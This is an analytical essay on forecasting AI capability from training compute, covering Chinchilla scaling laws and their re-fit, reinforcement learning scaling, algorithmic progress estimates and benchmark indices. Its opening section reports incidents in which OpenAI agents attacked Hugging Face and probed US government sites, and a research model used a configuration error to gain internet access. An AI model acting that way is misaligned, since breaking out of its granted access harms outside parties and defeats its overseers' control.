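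Slower growth in compute would not stop AI progress. Epoch AI also expects compute growth at the leading developers to slow unless AI transforms the economy, but it sees no reason to expect a "wall" around 2029. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow for years, new chips would keep improving, and researchers could continue testing ideas.

### Decisions to pause

Developers may also decide to train less than they could. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and early tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on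 hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. In the latest known update, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after barring internet access and fixing flaws that its own agents had found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* says the pause lasted 11 days and quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal inference had resumed.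 The statement does not mention pretraining, which may therefore have continued throughout the pause.

The direct effect on a forecast is small. Two weeks plus 11 days is 25 days, and a trend of 5x per year grows by about 12% in that time. That is less than the error in almost any estimate of a single run's compute.

The new safeguards may require more compute in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. When Reflection trained its Beam model with reinforcement learning, about 80% of the chips were generating attempts. With the same split, monitoring would increase the number of chips a run needs by about 16%.

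A long halt would matter far more, because six months without growth would leave the largest run at less than half the size it would have reached by growing 5x a year. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, the Los Angeles Times reports, but President Trump has said the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes." Forecasters cannot estimate the likelihood of such a halt from past growth rates, so it is better to treat it as a separate scenario than to lower the growth rate slightly every year.

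## How scaling laws predict a model's error from compute

The error that scaling laws predict is called the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave the next token a probability of 100% every time would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%.

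The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it:

L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable.
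- A ÷ N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B ÷ D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponents a and b determine how fast the two extra terms shrink.

The last two terms together make up the reducible loss. If a is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by about 21% and leaves the data term unchanged. A developer therefore has to increase both the number of parameters and the amount of training data to keep making progress.

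### Why the first two studies disagreed

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had already found that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute increase. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They concluded that developers should use most of any additional compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow about 5.5-fold and the data only 1.8-fold. Several developers followed this approach. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

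Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that as compute increases, model size and training data should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2-fold. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

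Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, one meant for about 130 billion tokens, so a loss measured earlier in the run was higher than a shorter run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length.

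*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found a different main cause. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These are a small share of a large model but about half of a model with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, left out the embedding parameters and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. The best model size then grew as compute to the power 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they trained five tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the learning rate schedule made much less difference.

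*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also nearly reproduced one of Kaplan's results by matching the original batch size and learning rate schedule and excluding the last layer from the parameter count. How much each cause contributed matters little to a forecaster, because the explanations all support Hoffmann's near-equal split for large models.

### The corrected constants

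Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and only the third used the formula. The formula's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They didn't have the data, so they reconstructed 240 usable training runs from the position and color of the points in one of the original paper's charts. They fitted the same formula to these runs and got an optimal ratio of about 20, in line with the other methods.

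The original fit was off because the software that searched for the best constants stopped too early, as the original researchers confirmed. Stopping early also made the published uncertainty far too small. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, so anyone using the printed value overstates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

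| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The re-fit is the better choice, but its constants are imprecise, especially B, whose standard error is more than half its value. Reading the losses from a chart's colors also limits the precision of each one to about 0.01.

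### What ten times as much compute buys

To predict loss from compute alone, we have to assume that the developer splits the compute between model and data in the best way. Researchers call such a run compute-optimal. Training compute C is about 6ND, so D = C ÷ 6N, and the formula becomes:

L = E + A ÷ N^a + B × (6N ÷ C)^b

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives:

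a × A ÷ N^a = b × B ÷ D^b

At this point, a 1% larger model and 1% more data reduce the loss by the same amount. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)), and the best amount of data therefore grows as C^(a/(a+b)). Putting these back into the formula makes both extra terms shrink at the same rate:

L − E is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b))

With Hoffmann's constants, ab/(a+b) is 0.3392 × 0.2849 ÷ 0.6241 = 0.155, so ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.155 = 70% of the reducible loss. With the re-fit, ab/(a+b) is 0.3478 × 0.3658 ÷ 0.7136 = 0.178, so ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.178 = 66%.

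| Increase in compute | Fall in reducible loss, Hoffmann's constants | Fall in reducible loss, re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (one year on the 2020–2025 trend) | 22% | 25% |
| 10× | 30% | 34% |
| 24× (GPT-4 to Grok 4) | 39% | 43% |
| 100× | 51% | 56% |

The total loss falls much less, because E does not change. A tenfold increase from Chinchilla's compute of about 5.9e23 FLOP lowers the total by 3.5% with Hoffmann's constants and by 2.7% with the re-fit. Hoffmann's constants give the larger percentage drop in total loss, but the smaller one in reducible loss, because their lower value of E leaves more loss to reduce. Percentages of reducible loss are therefore comparable only between estimates with the same E.

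Kaplan's formula for compute has no E term, so it predicts that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that this trend had to flatten eventually. A forecaster who used their formula today would expect far too much improvement in loss.

### Smaller models trained for longer

The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately overtrain some models, using far more than 20 tokens per parameter, to make them small and cheap to run.

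According to the re-fit, a developer would need 3.65 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion to match Chinchilla's predicted loss with half the parameters. Training would take 30% more compute, but running the model would take half as much per token, so total compute would break even after the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need 29 trillion training tokens and over five times Chinchilla's training compute, so it would have to process far more tokens for users before breaking even.

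An overtrained model therefore has a higher loss than its compute alone predicts. In the first example, a forecaster who assumed a compute-optimal run would underestimate the reducible loss by about 5%. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, not far from the optimum. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter and Beam on about 1,000, but both are mixture-of-experts models, for which the best ratio is different.

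### Sparse models and repeated data

A mixture-of-experts model can reach a given loss with less compute than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The analyst behind the projection to 2031 cites experiments in which a model that used an eighth of its parameters per token needed a third as much compute as a dense model, and one that used a thirtieth needed a sixth as much. It is unclear whether these gains hold at the largest scale. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an earlier study that found smaller gains from extra experts in larger models, but note that it kept the number of training tokens fixed, which may have understated the benefit.

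Sparse models also need more data. In the analyst's reading, the best number of tokens per active parameter rises by the same factors of three and six. A run of 1e28 FLOP needs about 180 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per active parameter, and about 450 trillion at 120, which is close to all the distinct text on the indexed web.

When fresh text runs short, developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended the Chinchilla formula to include repeated data and found that repetition helps, but less with each pass. Adding computer code to the text allowed about twice as much further scaling.

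The analyst considers four or five passes workable, but researchers are still studying how fast the value of additional passes falls. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examines how many passes a model can make before its performance gets worse. It studies diffusion models, which do not have to write text from left to right, so the answer may not apply to today's leading models. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) also studies training in multiple passes.

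We can still estimate the most that a data shortage could raise the loss. According to the re-fit, a dense model trained with 1e29 FLOP would ideally have 35 trillion parameters and be trained on 476 trillion tokens. Suppose the developer has only 200 trillion tokens and gains nothing by repeating them. It could use the same compute to train a model with 83 trillion parameters on them once. The reducible loss would be 5% higher, the same increase as from losing about a quarter of the compute. But the larger model would be much more expensive to run, and the shortage would raise a sparse model's loss by more.

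### How reinforcement learning scales

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning has no equally established law, partly because developers used little compute for it until recently. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran what they call the first large-scale systematic study. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 problems and measured every 100 training steps how often the model solved them, with 16 attempts at each. Their formula for this pass rate is an S-shaped curve:

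pass rate = S + (M − S) ÷ (1 + (H ÷ C)^k)

S is the pass rate at the start and M is the ceiling that the curve approaches. H is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, the study's best method had a k of about 2. With that value, a model has made 90% of the possible gain at three times H and 99% at ten times H, so even a very large increase in compute beyond that would hardly help.

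Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the rest, up to 100,000 hours. A fit to the first 16,000 hours of a larger mixture-of-experts model's run was also close up to 45,000 hours. Both predictions extended to only two to three times the fitted hours, and even the largest run was small. Its 100,000 GPU-hours equal about 250,000 H100-hours, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

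The study also found that the ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling too. Some methods that looked better at first did worse with more compute, so a developer that picks a method from short tests may choose the wrong one. Outside forecasters can learn little about a new method from a curve fitted to an earlier one.

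### Does reinforcement learning scale poorly?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that further gains from reinforcement learning will soon require too much compute. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for the later o3 model fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a similar range.

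Ord then compares this with pretraining compute, which grew about 100-fold with each GPT generation. Two earlier studies suggest that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much compute for answering. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering does, its compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation.

Increases in post-training compute have been manageable so far because post-training started from such a small base. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached that point. If Beam's reinforcement learning used 30–60% as much compute as its pretraining, as estimated earlier, a tenfold increase would multiply its total by about 3 to 4.5.

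Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use much longer reasoning, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model. Readers of *How well does RL scale?*, the web version of the essay, objected that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of reasoning. Ord agreed that developers would keep using it, but maintained that most of its benefit depends on spending more on each answer.

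Another reader questioned Ord's explanation that reinforcement learning scales poorly because it gives a model very little information per operation. If reinforcement learning were less efficient by a constant factor, the curve would shift but keep its slope, which gets worse only if efficiency falls during training. That can happen because models write longer attempts as training continues, and each attempt still ends in a single score. In DeepSeek's R1 work, attempts grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. The reader guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord accepted that longer attempts could explain part of the effect.

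Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning often improves performance through longer answers, but considers Ord's data too limited for strong conclusions. OpenAI's original chart had few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and methods have probably improved since. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI also expects the cost burden of long answers to shrink, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 5–10 each year.

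Ord's conclusion depends heavily on the slope. If the slope were twice as steep, the millionfold increase would become a thousandfold one. Ord's point about cost is stronger, because it follows from simple arithmetic once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord still saw room for two more tenfold increases and expected a clear slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026.

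### Beyond the range of the data

Today's largest training runs use far more compute than the runs researchers used to fit the Chinchilla formula. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used compute budgets of up to 3e21 FLOP. Training Chinchilla took about 200 times that maximum, and training Grok 4 took about 170,000 times.

A formula that fits its data well may not predict well outside the range of that data. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on published training runs. In one test, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in the data it was fitted to, but its error was about three times as large far outside the range of that data as inside it. A newer formula had about half of Chinchilla's error within the range but was hardly better far outside it.

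The two sets of Chinchilla constants give predictions that diverge as compute grows. For an optimal run at Chinchilla's compute, the original constants predict a loss of 1.92 and the re-fit predicts 1.97. At Grok 4's compute, they predict 1.77 and 1.86. If the re-fit is right, a loss of 1.77 is impossible, because the re-fit's irreducible loss is 1.82. The original constants' prediction falls below 1.82 at about 3e25 FLOP, slightly above the estimate for GPT-4. Outsiders can't use newer models to tell which set is right, since loss also depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

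Even a correct prediction of loss is not enough to predict how useful a model will be. By the re-fit, Chinchilla's loss should have been only 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Loss is an average over all tokens, and many of them have little to do with solving a problem.

Reinforcement learning has a similar gap. In some of Khatri and colleagues' runs, the pass rate on the reserved problems kept rising after scores on other tests stopped improving. Ord adds that developers apply reinforcement learning mainly to tasks with checkable answers, so progress on benchmarks may be a weaker sign of a model's other abilities than it used to be.

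## How to estimate the capability that more compute buys

The next step in a forecast, from a model's loss to its capability, is less reliable than the loss formulas.

### From loss to task scores

A model's loss can fall smoothly while its score on a task stays flat and then rises sharply. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of such tasks. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Multiple-choice tests also hide early progress, because a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. Scores level off again near the maximum.

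Some scores don't follow even this pattern, because the loss averages over all kinds of text and a task may depend on only a few of them. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used small models to predict the scores of one with 6.9 billion parameters. The predictions were accurate for the average over many tasks but much noisier for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the 46 tasks from that work and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

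Some of these failures come from how the experiments were designed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models in that study had very similar losses. The 39% is therefore a reason to be cautious about predictions for single tasks, but we cannot treat it as the success rate for today's much larger models.

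It can help to predict task scores in two steps. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the task scores of models with 7 and 13 billion. One curve predicts the loss on the task itself, and another converts that loss into accuracy. Forecasters care most about hard reasoning tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tried earlier methods of this kind on them.

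### The ECI and the time horizon

Since averages are easier to predict than single tasks, forecasters prefer scales that combine many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

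C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If s is 4, a model scores 12% when its capability is half a unit below the difficulty and 88% when it is half a unit above. A single benchmark therefore measures progress over only a narrow range of capability. Scores from models tested on several of the same benchmarks link these ranges into one long scale, with no assumptions about compute or dates.

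The ECI uses the same method with different units. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On the original scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 units and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year.

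The time horizon is easier to interpret. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

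The two scales largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives a time horizon of about three hours for GPT-5. Because the relationship is exponential, an error of 0.2 units in capability, roughly the spread among the ten best models at the time, changes the time horizon by a factor of two. Frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to the time horizon doubling every four months.

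That average may hide an acceleration. In the best fit to the data, growth rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. But in simulations without acceleration, the same method produced a false detection 38% of the time on average.

Both scales also have the weaknesses of the tests they are based on. Many benchmarks are unrealistic, and a single number cannot show that one model is better at programming and another at interpreting images.

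### Why a trend line does not isolate compute

If training compute grew exactly fivefold every year, a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute would look the same as a chart of capability against time. Developers also improved their algorithms, data and post-training over the same period, so anyone who estimated the effect of compute by fitting a line to the first chart would attribute the gains from all of these improvements to compute.

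Analysts usually estimate how much capability the extra compute should have added and attribute the rest of the gain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that this resembles the way economists measure productivity. If analysts overestimate the contribution of compute, they underestimate the contribution of methods, and vice versa.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of compute is to compare models that one developer trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues did this for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. They fitted a straight line:

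C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures what compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. The slopes for individual generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which gives 7 to 11 points.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the same comparison for the time horizon, using Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. In its estimate, the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies it by 2.8. The average slope from the Llama comparison implies a factor of 4.2, but the slope for Llama 3.1 alone also implies 2.8. The studies therefore probably differ because they used different models.

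GPT-4.5 provides a rough check on these numbers. It used about 12 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which should have added 0.42 units at the average slope, and it scored 0.49 units higher. Extra compute can therefore account for nearly all of the gain, although OpenAI also had almost two years to improve its methods. The reasoning model o1 scored 0.19 units higher than GPT-4.5. Post-training had become a large source of progress, which a forecast based only on pretraining compute would have missed.

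### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods since a reference date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this gain as the factor by which a developer using the old methods would have to increase compute to reach the same capability. Most researchers call this gain algorithmic progress, although it includes the effect of better data.

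If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic progress is 3x a year, effective compute grows:

5 × 3 = 15x a year

Suppose the largest training run uses 5e26 FLOP. Two years later, the largest run would use 25 times as much, or 1.25e28 FLOP. Better methods would make each operation worth nine of the old ones, so the later run would have an effective compute of about 1.1e29 FLOP, the amount needed to match it with the original methods. On a log scale, better methods would account for 41% of the growth in effective compute.

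At the average slope from the Llama models, growth of 15x a year would raise the best ECI score by about 11 points a year. The lowest and highest slopes give 8 and 13 points, both below the measured 14. Algorithmic progress faster than 3x a year could explain the difference.

Other sources use different growth rates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows 10x a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the contribution from better algorithms at 2x to 6x a year.

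The definition works less well for distilled models, which learn from a larger teacher model. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But a developer cannot use distillation to make its largest training run perform as if it had used 30 times the compute, because the developer would first need a better teacher.

### From 3x to 60x a year

The most cited estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the result. The compute needed for a given performance halved every estimated 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to progress of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x. A later calculation with updated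 data gave a much wider interval, from 1.5x to 64x.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper uses a slope k of 0.168, taken from the Llama models. Among the best models, the quality of methods b rose by 0.297 units a year. To produce the same gain, compute would have had to grow by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x, a year. The slope from Llama 2 gives an estimate of 4x, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 figure as suspect but gives no strong reason to exclude it.

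The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks which models reached each capability level with the least training compute from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16× a year across the levels, and by about 60× a year in a subjectively weighted average.

| Estimate | What it covers | Progress per year | Range |
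|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, mostly pretraining | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| Ho and colleagues | Best models, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training stages | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, expectation for the next year | Cheapest models at each level | 20× | 2–200× |

These studies partly measure different things. The model that reaches an old capability level with the least compute may get much of its efficiency from a larger teacher model, whose compute the usual figures leave out. We can use the rate at which this minimum falls to estimate how soon a smaller developer will catch up. It probably overstates how much the leading developers' methods improve, so I would use 3x to 10x to forecast the largest runs.

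The estimates also cover different periods. Those that end in 2023 exclude the roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models. Estimates for later years can include some of it, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure the gain properly.

Small samples cause even larger errors. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used perhaps a fifth of the compute. If we treated that difference as a month of algorithmic progress, efficiency would be growing by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, per year. More likely, OpenAI already had better methods than xAI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability differs between developers by up to a factor of 61.

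These differences can also bias the large statistical studies. The 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. Epoch AI says this objection could be "quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Better data or better algorithms?

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tried to separate the gains from better data from those of better model designs and training methods. It trained small models with different combinations of published methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 1e19 FLOP per model. By the end of the period, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better designs and methods had cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

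The combined gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44x, so an analyst who combines improvements from separate papers this way can easily overstate total progress.

According to the podcast, filtering data may matter less for large models, which have more capacity for mediocre text. Large models also depend on design changes that keep training stable, and the value of those changes barely shows in small tests. The experiment gives a credible lower rate for small models, but it does not refute estimates of 3x or more at the frontier.

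### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements give larger gains in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether known inventions could explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern features from a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the features and the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

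The researchers then trained both types of network at several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. If this trend continued to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP, the gain would be 352-fold. Adopting Chinchilla's split between model size and data would add a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements a factor of 2.6:

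352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

That leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data or errors in the extrapolation. By this account, most of the measured algorithmic progress came from using two inventions at ever larger scale.

The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as compute grows, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A forecaster who extends the 63% rate would therefore predict continued progress even if nobody invented anything new.

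The study is good evidence that gains can depend on scale, but weak evidence for the exact factors. Its largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated their results by about five orders of magnitude in compute. They also did not test data or post-training.

### Does algorithmic progress itself need more compute?

If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, with fixed compute, capabilities would eventually stop improving however good the algorithms became.

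Researchers also need compute to discover improvements. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer without enough compute for large experiments may also miss ideas that work only in large models.

The opposing view is that good researchers, including AI systems, could find enough improvements with the compute they have. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models what would happen if AI replaced all human researchers at an AI company, assuming that half of recent progress came from software and half from compute. In such models, more research effort can speed up software progress without a matching increase in hardware.

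This view has some support. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that automated researchers could test many improvements in pretraining data by running experiments. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. This suggests that progress doesn't always need larger final training runs, but it may still need experiments, because developers' total R&D compute kept growing.

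Epoch AI leans toward thinking that compute will be a strong bottleneck. The evidence is too thin to settle this, so a forecaster should calculate both cases. The table starts from the earlier example of 5x growth in compute and 3x in algorithms. In the second row, compute grows half as fast in logarithmic terms.

| Growth of compute per year | Effective compute if algorithms keep improving 3× | Effective compute if algorithms slow in proportion |
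|---|---|---|
| 5× | 15× | 15× |
| 2.24× | 6.7× | 3.9× |
| No growth | 3× | No growth |

In the second row, progress continues at 70% of its former pace if algorithms improve independently of compute, and at 50% if they do not. The choice of assumption matters most when compute stops growing, because progress then continues steadily under the first assumption and stops under the second.

### A forecast for slower compute growth

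Whitfill and colleagues worked out what the compute-dependent view implies for the time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute spent on experiments. If the supply of experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to that growth rate. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of R&D compute, so if R&D compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

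The researchers took OpenAI's past R&D compute and the company's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute keeps growing at about its previous rate until 2028 and then slows. They compared the result with a forecast that extends the past trend.

| Time horizon | Effect of slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One month at 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
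| One month at 80% success | Seven years later |
| One week at 50% success | Two years later, or seven if returns to compute diminish |

The delay is longer for more demanding milestones, because models reach the easier ones before compute growth slows.

This forecast depends on several assumptions:

- Experimental compute, not the number or quality of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This excludes by assumption the possibility that automated research could speed up progress on fixed hardware.
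- Experiments and training runs keep roughly constant shares of R&D compute.
- The relationship between effective compute and the time horizon stays the same at much larger scales.

The researchers tested some of these. When they included research staff, halving compute growth reduced time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A single slope fitted the Llama and Qwen models well, but the slope flattened slightly for the largest models, so they also calculated a case with diminishing returns, which gives the longer delay in the last row.

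The dates are probably too late, because they extend a trend in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, and growth has been faster since 2024. OpenAI's spending plans have also changed. The proportional rule is more useful than the dates, because a forecaster can apply it to newer projections of compute. But it holds only while training runs grow along with the rest of R&D compute. If a developer's largest run stopped growing while its experiments kept expanding, the time horizon would grow more slowly than the rule predicts.

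### Compute spent on answering

A developer can also raise performance by letting a model use more compute for each answer. The model can reason for longer, or write many answers and select the best. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI, treats this as a substitute for training compute:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in answering compute)^(1/m)

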